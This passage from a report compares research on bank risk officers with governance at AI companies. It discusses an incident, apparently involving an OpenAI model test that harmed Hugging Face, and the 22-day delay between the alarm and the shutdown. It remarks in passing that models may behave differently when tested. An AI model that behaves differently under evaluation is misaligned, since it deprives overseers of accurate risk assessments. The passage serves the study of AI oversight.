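Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with part of this problem by following the same banks over time. A bank's long-standing caution can't explain why its risk falls after it strengthens its risk function. But a new chief executive might make the bank more cautious and hire a powerful risk officer in the same year, and the data wouldn't show which change lowered the risk. Conversely, a bank that plans to take more risk may hire a better risk officer first, which would make risk officers look less useful than they are.

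### How far the banking results carry over

The banking studies measure losses to the bank and its shareholders. In the Hugging Face case, the harm fell on a company other than OpenAI. A risk officer who is good at protecting OpenAI's shareholders might have paid little attention to a test of a model that no customer would ever use. To hope for a similar benefit, an AI company has to make harm to outsiders part of the officer's job.

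Bank risk officers can also measure risk better. They can see each day how much a trading desk stands to lose and compare it with a limit in dollars. Their counterparts at AI companies would have to rely on benchmark scores, alarms and expert guesses, and the models may behave differently when tested. Independence is no less useful as a result, but an independent officer may be just as uncertain as everybody else.

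Nor can anyone repeat the studies on frontier developers yet, because there are too few of them. Suppose six of the 12 companies in the framework ratings had a strong risk officer, and three companies, all without one, went on to have a serious incident. If risk officers made no difference, the probability that all three incidents would fall in that half by chance is

(6 × 5 × 4) / (12 × 11 × 10) ≈ 9%

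Even this perfect pattern would not be statistically significant at the 5% level that researchers usually require. The real companies also differ in size, the models they build and how much they disclose.

The finding about reporting lines is the most useful one for AI companies because it concerns how warnings reach the board. A risk officer who reports to the chief executive depends on the chief executive to pass warnings to the board. But at OpenAI, the warnings seem to have stopped much lower down, between the team that saw the message board in May, the on-call staff in June and the leaders who handled the outage in July. A direct line to the board would have helped only if somebody had told the risk officer. The weak results for board independence are also a reason for caution, since the Joint Commitment relies on an independent board committee as its last layer.

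AI companies could produce better evidence with fairly little effort by publishing how long they take to act on warnings. In the Hugging Face case, 22 days passed between the alarm on 27 June and the start of the final shutdown on 19 July. Including near misses would give a company many more cases to learn from than the few that end in a break-in, and a risk officer could see whether the delay was getting shorter. Someone outside the company would need to check the figures, because a company can make its average look better by not recording the warnings it ignored.
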